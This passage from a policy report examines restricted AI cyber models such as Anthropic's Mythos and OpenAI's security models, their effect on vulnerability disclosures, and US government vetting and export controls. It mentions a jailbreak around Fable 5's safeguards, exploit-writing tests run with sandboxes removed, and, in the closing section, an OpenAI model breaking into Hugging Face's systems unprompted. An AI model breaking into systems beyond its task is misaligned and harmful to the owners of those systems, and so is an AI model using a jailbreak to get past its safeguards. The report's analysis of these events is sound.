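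The group with access has 13 firms: Anthropic, its eleven launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could get Mythos. Adding Russian firms, which published only ten vulnerabilities in the period, made no difference. As a check, Mosk also used 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. That comparison stops in May because some of these firms may have been among the roughly 150 organisations Anthropic gave access to in June.

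The main estimate covers the six months before the April launch and the six months after it. It comes from this equation:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more vulnerabilities than Tenda, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed every firm's numbers at once. *β* is the extra growth at firms with access after both adjustments. Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784, which means that access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2.

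This is right only if both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without Glasswing. Their growth did not clearly differ in the months before access, and the equation showed no effect when Mosk set the launch date a year earlier as a test.

| Measure, for the 13 firms | Before access | Estimated change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed, per firm and month | 29 | 36 more (about 120%) |
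| High-impact vulnerabilities, per firm and month | 14.5 | 23 more (about 150%) |
| Share that attackers exploited within a month | 1.4% | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Number that attackers exploited within three months, all firms together | About 6.5 a month | No clear change |

High-impact flaws are those with more potential damage than the median recent vulnerability. The increase extended beyond memory errors, which AI finds easily because they make a program crash. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also roughly doubled.

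The actual average rose from 29 vulnerabilities per firm per month to 116. This is much more than the table suggests, because the equation gives every firm equal weight and the increase was largest at the biggest firms. Microsoft's count rose from about 100 a month to 592 between June and September. Another method, which gives large firms more weight, yields an estimate that access roughly tripled disclosures.

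The clearest sign that Mythos helped is the rise in published vulnerabilities that firms' own staff had found. The average firm published about 4 of these a month before it had access and 32 a month afterwards. The firms don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

The extra work didn't noticeably slow down fixes. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when they ship a fix. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so they don't show how many others were waiting to be fixed.

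### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

The exploited share fell mostly because the 13 firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, rather than because attackers exploited fewer. Before the launch, the firms together disclosed about 380 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose another 470 a month that nobody attacks, the share drops to 0.8% even though attackers exploit as many as before. Microsoft's August release patched 418 vulnerabilities, only one of which attackers were already exploiting (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*).

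Even so, the result is reassuring. So many disclosures could have caused a wave of attacks on machines that hadn't been updated, but Mosk found no sign of one in the first three months after publication. The number of these firms' flaws with public exploit code did rise by about two thirds, and attackers may not have had time to use more of them. The pattern extends beyond Glasswing firms. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of published flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year but that the number exploited wasn't growing.

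Attackers exploit so few flaws that the estimates are imprecise. The estimates rule out a doubling of the number of flaws exploited at the 13 firms, but not a smaller rise or fall. Mosk calls the drop in the share of flaws exploited suggestive rather than established.

If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days used in attacks should eventually fall. It hasn't yet, but Mythos probably wasn't available when attackers developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms also have only about four such zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect this soon.

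### What happened to outside researchers

Many software companies pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who found flaws in 2024, well before Glasswing launched. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code found 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They found about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

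Mosk concludes that the firms' own AI-assisted searches were finding the flaws first, so researchers moved to code that Mythos hadn't searched. If so, companies without access benefited too, because more people were examining their software. The change per researcher was small. Someone who had mostly worked on the 13 firms' code found about one fewer flaw there every two years.

But total outside reports to these firms roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm per month, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. These newcomers didn't have Mythos, though many were presumably using public AI models. They may have beaten established researchers to some flaws, in which case Mythos wasn't the only reason those researchers left. Part of the decline among established researchers may also have started in 2025.

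### How much the comparison can prove

Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the world for Glasswing. They had big security teams and usage credits from Anthropic, and some had strong AI of their own. Google, for example, makes security models and had one of the largest increases in disclosures. Excluding Google reduces the estimated rise from about 120% to about 100%.

Some of the increase probably came from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February, two months before Glasswing. Chinese firms couldn't use that model either. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February, the estimated effect of Mythos falls to about 63%. That may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March, so the February estimate includes some of its effect.

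The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms gives a rise of only about 40%. Most of the difference from the main result may be due to timing, because this smaller figure covers only April and May, when the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also much smaller than it later became. Some of the 26 firms could also have had Mythos already, since Anthropic never named the more than 40 other organisations it admitted in April. That would make the effect of access look smaller than it was.

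Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. They must report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and Chinese law limits what anyone may tell organisations abroad. There is little sign of a clampdown after April, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Chinese vendors published more flaws themselves, up from 46 a month to 62, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. Public records can't show whether the authorities kept other flaws secret.

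Disclosures are an imperfect measure of discoveries. Mosk's estimate of the benefit could be too low because firms may not publish a flaw until months after finding it, or too high because some firms may have started publishing minor flaws that they would once have fixed quietly. The study also records when a company issues a fix, not when customers install it.

The study's biggest limit is that it compares firms that had access with firms that didn't, so it cannot show that restricting Mythos worked better than a broad release would have. To show that, Mosk would need to know what attackers would have done with Mythos in April, and how many more flaws other defenders would have found with it. The months after the launch also weren't a clean test of restriction, because OpenAI was selling a model with similar skills by the end of April, and Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public from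 July, while the disclosure gap was still wide.

Defenders outside a partner list can get a lot done quickly when they are fixing their own code, which suggests that broader access might help. In May, Anthropic began offering business customers Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and suggests fixes. Anthropic reported that in three weeks, customers had used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos and was available to everyone. The figure doesn't measure how serious the flaws were.

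### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published more detail than most organisations about how it used Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of them were high severity, meaning an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. One flaw in a rarely used part of the browser was 20 years old.

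Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271 found with Mythos, Mozilla's staff found another 111, about a third of them also with Mythos, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods. In total, nearly three quarters of the bugs fixed that month were found with Mythos.

Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that two months earlier, the public model Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla changed its methods as well as the model between that count and the 271, so the twelvefold increase doesn't measure the model's improvement alone. After Anthropic sent the first flaws, Mozilla built software that gives the model a file to search, makes it write a test to trigger each suspected bug, and discards those it can't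 reproduce. Mozilla found many flaws by using this system with Opus 4.6 before switching to Mythos. It credits both the better models and its own system, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects.

One of the 271 flaws usually wouldn't be enough to take over a computer, because Firefox runs the code from web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the program, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla normally assumes that any flaw might be usable and spends its time on fixes instead of writing exploits to check. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, but the tests had removed the sandbox and other protections, as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains.

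Firefox's earlier defences also blocked one of Mythos's attack routes. Researchers had previously found several ways out of the sandbox by tampering with shared objects in the browser's code. Mozilla had responded by locking those objects, which meant it did not have to find and fix each flaw separately. Its logs show that Mythos tried this route many times and failed.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, was optimistic that defenders could eventually find every flaw. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla saying it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found. Mozilla acknowledged in May that more bugs remained, and OpenAI later found 81 serious ones with GPT-6 Cyber. Some of those may be in newer code, but Mythos had probably missed many of them.

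More than 100 people contributed code to fix the flaws, and others checked reports, tested patches and managed the releases. Few open-source projects could find that many people. Holley warned that many maintainers have neither access to these tools nor the capacity to deal with the flaws the tools find, according to TechSpot's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*.

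Even a well-known project could have trouble getting access. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes signing a contract for Mythos and then waiting for weeks. Someone else eventually ran the model and sent a report. Curl runs on billions of devices, so by Anthropic's own standard it should have been among the first projects to get access.

Curl's security team spent several hours on the five vulnerabilities the report called "confirmed" and concluded that only one was real, and it was minor. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Mythos also found about twenty bugs that it didn't classify as security problems, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg saw no sign that it was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous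 eight to ten months. But those tools had already found the easy bugs, so comparing totals isn't a fair test of Mythos.

### The backlog in checking and fixing

In May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the systems that handle internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders couldn't check the total because the partners hadn't disclosed most of the flaws. The total is also much larger than Mosk's estimate of roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, so either many flaws were still waiting for a fix or partners were counting some that will never need a public notice.

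Anthropic reported that in its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human experts had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real and that 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. If the rest are like the ones they checked, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

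Each finding goes through several people. Someone at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks that nobody has already fixed it and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it. Anthropic skips the first stage and sends everything when maintainers ask, but many maintainers already receive large numbers of plausible but wrong reports written by AI. A volunteer may need an afternoon to disprove a report that a model can produce in minutes.

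Even quick checks add up to a lot of work. By November 2, Claude had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. If each of the remaining 31,590 took two hours, one person working full time would need about 35 years.

The table shows how the backlog developed. The September column combines two sources because *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's dashboard with its more detailed public ledger.

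| | May 22 | September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 (ledger) | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 (serious flaws only) | 421 (dashboard) | 629 |

Between September and November, Anthropic roughly doubled the number of flaws it had reported, but the number of patches grew by only about 200. Reports were reaching maintainers faster, so more of the backlog was now with them. Many had only recently received the reports, and more patches may follow. But between May and November, Claude added candidate flaws about four times as fast as Anthropic reported them. Part of the increase in candidates may reflect a change in what was counted, since the November total includes flaws found by other Claude models.

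Garrity also questions how good the findings are. Among flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude considered 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings are real, but the ledger's figures don't necessarily contradict it. Anthropic counts a finding as real if the bug exists, even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't think it's worth fixing. For a busy maintainer, a report of a real but unimportant bug can be nearly as much of a nuisance as a false report.

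The dashboard and the ledger also show different numbers of flaws with patches, 421 and 202. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when others' records look unreliable, but anyone can check this discrepancy.

Unfixed flaws are dangerous because others can find them too. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace so far. By September, the ledger listed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, because someone else who wanted them fixed had found them first. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws and wouldn't have to wait for anyone to check a report.

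### Results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Cyber are harder to compare with Glasswing's. Shao reports that they come from OpenAI's own tests, so they show what the model can do rather than what approved defenders in the Daybreak programme achieved with it. For Linux, OpenAI also counted exploits rather than fixes. Those exploits involved hundreds of previously unknown flaws, which would be a lot of work for the kernel's maintainers.

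OpenAI's Codex Security was one of the three main AI tools behind the 200 to 300 curl fixes that Stenberg counted before Mythos arrived. This is a small piece of evidence about outside use of an OpenAI product, and Stenberg doesn't say how many fixes came from each tool.

Mosk's study includes Google as a Glasswing member. Disclosures in Google's products rose from 70 per month before the launch to 671 per month between June and September. The study can't show what Google's own Fairwind Program did for defenders, because Fairwind started in September, the last month of the main comparison.

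### Countries without access

Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control, because it gave a strategic technology to firms in some countries and denied it to firms in others. Chinese firms had AI tools, but GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models available to them during the study, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score.

The resulting security gap is between software made in different countries, not between the people who live in them. A factory in Shanghai that runs Windows gets Microsoft's patches, while a household in Ohio with a Chinese router gets no direct benefit from Glasswing. Insecure Chinese products can also harm people who don't own any, because attackers often take over routers and cameras that have known flaws and use them together to attack others.

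Admitting Chinese firms would also have been risky, because under the two-day reporting rule, many of the vulnerabilities that Mythos found would have been reported to the Chinese government before a patch existed. Outside researchers may have partly filled the gap, since those who moved away from the 13 firms' code also reported more flaws in Chinese products. Mosk bases that estimate on very few people.

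The study provides little evidence about America's allies. All the launch partners were American, and the group of 26 other large firms includes both American companies, such as Oracle, and foreign ones, such as Germany's SAP. A European software maker without Mythos in April and May may also have fallen behind, but Mosk doesn't measure this separately.

Chinese firms gained a much better option in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The main comparison ended in September, so it is too early to know whether these firms will find their flaws as quickly as the Glasswing firms did, or whether attackers with the same model will find them first.

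## Government control of releases and agreements between rivals

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a cyber-capable model and who could use it. The US government tested some models before release, but only if their developers agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in May, Tom's Hardware reported, and by then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials approved the first customers for OpenAI's newest model.

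### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an order on vetting AI models less than two weeks after postponing the signing ceremony for a similar order. He had worried that the earlier order could dull America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). PPC Land notes that the new voluntary scheme closely resembles a mandatory one from the Biden years, which Trump had revoked in January 2025.

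The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires several agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

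Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although many news reports described them as ending with the public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for three weeks, the government could have it 51 days before ordinary customers.

The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, argues that companies would feel obliged to take part anyway. The tests are secret, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking. Developers that take part also get government help placing their models with important customers, which rivals that stay out don't get.

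### The ban on foreign users

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

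The letter's legal basis was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

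The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. This was the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate an exploit for one of these vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too. If Anthropic's findings are right, the ban kept foreigners from using Fable for something a Chinese model could already do.

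Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Still, officials could reasonably worry that a technique that exposed minor flaws would soon lead to one that exposed serious ones. Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

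On June 26, a second letter let approved partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed off the market, although it had stronger safeguards. Officials could check a short list of partners but not the general public, which may explain the difference. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

By then Anthropic had added the stricter classifier and promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, and no law required them.

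### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had its own model ready on June 26. It announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. AsiaOne reported that there were roughly 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving them one at a time. OpenAI objected to making this arrangement a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users, but accepted it as the quickest way to a broad release.

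OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not reach its Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's own safety framework therefore allowed a general release with safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported that the company released Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it.

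Critics with different politics objected. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" without any law or process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary order had turned out to be a mandatory system of advance approval.

### Why the two companies fared differently

On June 22, while Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI released the stronger version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Axios asked the White House and OpenAI about the difference in treatment and got no reply.

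| Model | Intended users | Government action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone, with cyber safeguards | Licence required for foreign nationals | Unavailable for 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Chosen partners | Same letter; some partners exempted on June 26 | Unavailable for 14 days, then available to some US organisations |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 22 version | Verified defenders | No announced restriction | Released as planned |
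| GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone, with cyber safeguards | Request for a limited preview | Limited to about 20 customers for 13 days |

Earlier contact with officials doesn't explain the difference. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI had discussed its June announcements with the government and worked with CAISI on testing GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

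Who could use each model partly explains the difference in treatment. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders it had checked, while anyone could buy Fable. But the letter also covered Mythos 5, which went only to chosen partners. Officials had a specific report about Fable, and they may have included Mythos 5 because it is the same underlying model.

Politics may also have played a part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Axios later mentioned reports of personality clashes between the company and the administration. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried" about Mythos. Sacks accepted that the warning had some truth to it. Favouritism towards OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, though, because officials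 restricted Sol four days after GPT-5.5-Cyber came out.

If the government restricts only the company that warns of a danger, other companies may learn not to give warnings. In the earlier two-developer game, when the harm is set at 3, both developers release and score −1.5 each. Suppose the government adds a penalty of 3 for releasing. If the penalty applies to both, each does better by restricting, and both score 0. If it applies only to the developer that gave the warning, that developer restricts and scores −4, while its rival releases and scores +1. Compared with having no penalty, the developer that gave the warning loses 2.5 points and its rival gains 2.5.

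A company that expected such treatment might test less thoroughly or describe its results more mildly. It might also report jailbreaks in a competitor's model, hoping to get it banned. Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, had little reason to do that, but a direct competitor would have a reason.

Officials' delay of Sol doesn't seem to have discouraged OpenAI from disclosing risks publicly. Only weeks later, in August, it warned that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. Hiding a danger is also risky, because a government that discovers it later may react more harshly. It is harder to know whether companies became less frank in private.

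Anthropic has proposed making official reactions more predictable with a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. This criterion is another form of the marginal-risk argument, so the same jailbreak would score lower each year as other available models improved.

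### How vetting works now

On August 4, the White House presented a finished version of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but it did not intend to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting had agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). The public doesn't know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed further unknowns, such as who had access to the framework and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

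The June order and the release of Sol suggest the following steps:

1. The developer tells the government about a model it is building and asks whether it is covered.
2. The NSA director decides, using the classified tests.
3. If the model is covered, the government gets access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who use the model next.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

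The order does not require government approval for the last step, but OpenAI waited for approval with Sol. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Since the June ban, developers have known that the Commerce Department may act against a release it dislikes, which makes official requests hard to refuse.

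Secrecy helps the companies that have seen the rules. A start-up planning to launch a security model in October may have to wait a month if it asks whether the model is covered, and may get a letter like Anthropic's if it doesn't. OpenAI knows the rules and can schedule the review while it finishes its safeguards. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Early testing matters most for open weights because nobody can recall them after release, so it is a poor arrangement if their developers know the least about the review.

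Government review can change who launches first only if it takes longer for some developers than for others. If two companies finish comparable models on the same day and one is approved in 10 days and the other in 30, the first has 20 days to sign up customers before the other launches. Developers would then compete for quick approval, perhaps by preparing better safeguards or by cultivating officials. Outsiders can't tell which works, because the government doesn't publish review times or reasons.

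The NSA's role creates another difficulty because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. Getting a new model a month before most defenders could help it do both. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models but doesn't define them.

### Britain's testers and other governments

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AISI, which usually tests such models before release, reportedly didn't have access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It was the second such case for Anthropic that month.

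A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet Anthropic had said in June that AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Both statements can be true only if American testers had finished testing Fable 5 first or the policy was newer than the official implied.

The companies didn't stop working with AISI for good. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But a long delay would matter even if AISI eventually got every model. Its testing can expose jailbreaks, as it did with GPT-5.5, and developers can fix them more safely before release. AISI also publishes comparisons between companies, whereas the NSA's tests are secret.

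Other governments have tried to get access for their own defenders. On June 1, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, PPC Land reported. The American ban eleven days later covered foreign governments as well as companies. At the time, OpenAI was arranging verified access for several allied countries and EU bodies. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic had refused a request for Mythos from a member of a Chinese think tank. China's embassy said the request had nothing to do with its government.

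The June ban made allies doubt that they could rely on such agreements. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the French president warned against building on models that somebody could switch off overnight. The paper compares relying on such models to relying on GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was a US ally.

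Few countries can afford to train a leading AI model, so the paper recommends cheaper protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, running models on domestic servers and keeping open-weight models in reserve. It also warns that China could restrict its companies' future models. If the threat of American bans leads more countries to support their own developers, more companies will decide separately whether to release models, and the chance that one publishes a dangerous model will rise.

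### Why rivals can't simply agree on limits

OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid a release race by agreeing to hold back models, but American antitrust law makes that risky. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to keep a better product off the market could count as one. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

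A company may still hold back on its own, even after watching a rival do so, because the law is concerned with whether they agreed. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the claim succeeded, even a public offer to wait if rivals do could become legally risky.

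Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, the Associated Press reported, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Whether companies need a waiver depends on the kind of safety work. They can warn each other about a jailbreak without preventing anyone from selling a model, and the common severity scale probably carries little risk for the same reason. Agreeing on a release date or a limit on models' hacking skill is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so a waiver would make more difference for those agreements.

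Antitrust experts disagree about how much the law should change. Most of those asked by a business group opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption could let the largest companies use safety as an excuse to shut out cheaper competitors. Guidance avoids that danger, but it wouldn't bind private customers, such as those who sued in September.

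This uncertainty matters most in the middle case of the two-developer game, where each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. The companies could build that trust by discussing their plans, but antitrust law discourages them from doing so.

### Attempts at common rules

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

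The Paris Call barely changes the incentive to release first. A signatory can launch whenever it likes and decide for itself whether outside testing is appropriate. Shared alerts might make a reckless release slightly more embarrassing, and they could help other companies prepare for an attack. But if a signatory held a model back, Google would still sell a comparable one.

On November 30, OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they could show adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average,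 as unsure of the next token as if it had eight equally likely choices.

If every leading developer accepted such a limit, none could get ahead by building a stronger model first. They could still race to reach the limit, and then to prove that their safeguards justified exceeding it. Competing to prove safeguards might be useful if an independent body judged the proof, but if each company judged its own, the one with the lowest standards would exceed the limit first.

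Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.

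OpenAI's security models give some support to this objection. The June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with about 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had made it more capable at security work as well as more permissive. OpenAI hasn't published perplexity scores for the two, but specialised training can greatly improve a model's ability to write exploits without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore leave developers free to compete on hacking skill. A limit based on hacking tests would be more direct, though those tests quickly become too easy for new models.

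An agreement on any such limit would also need protection from antitrust claims. A law could provide that protection by making the limit compulsory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress as of early December. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would affect the race differently.

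| Proposal | Rule on releases | Likely effect on the incentive to release first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Small unless developers expect the regulator to use its power |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Large, though developers may race to apply |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against others, possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Potentially large, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

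The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make a developer pay if its model broke into another company's systems unprompted, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The rule might not apply when a criminal customer uses a model to attack someone, since the model is doing what its user asked. The power to block a release matters more for that kind of harm.

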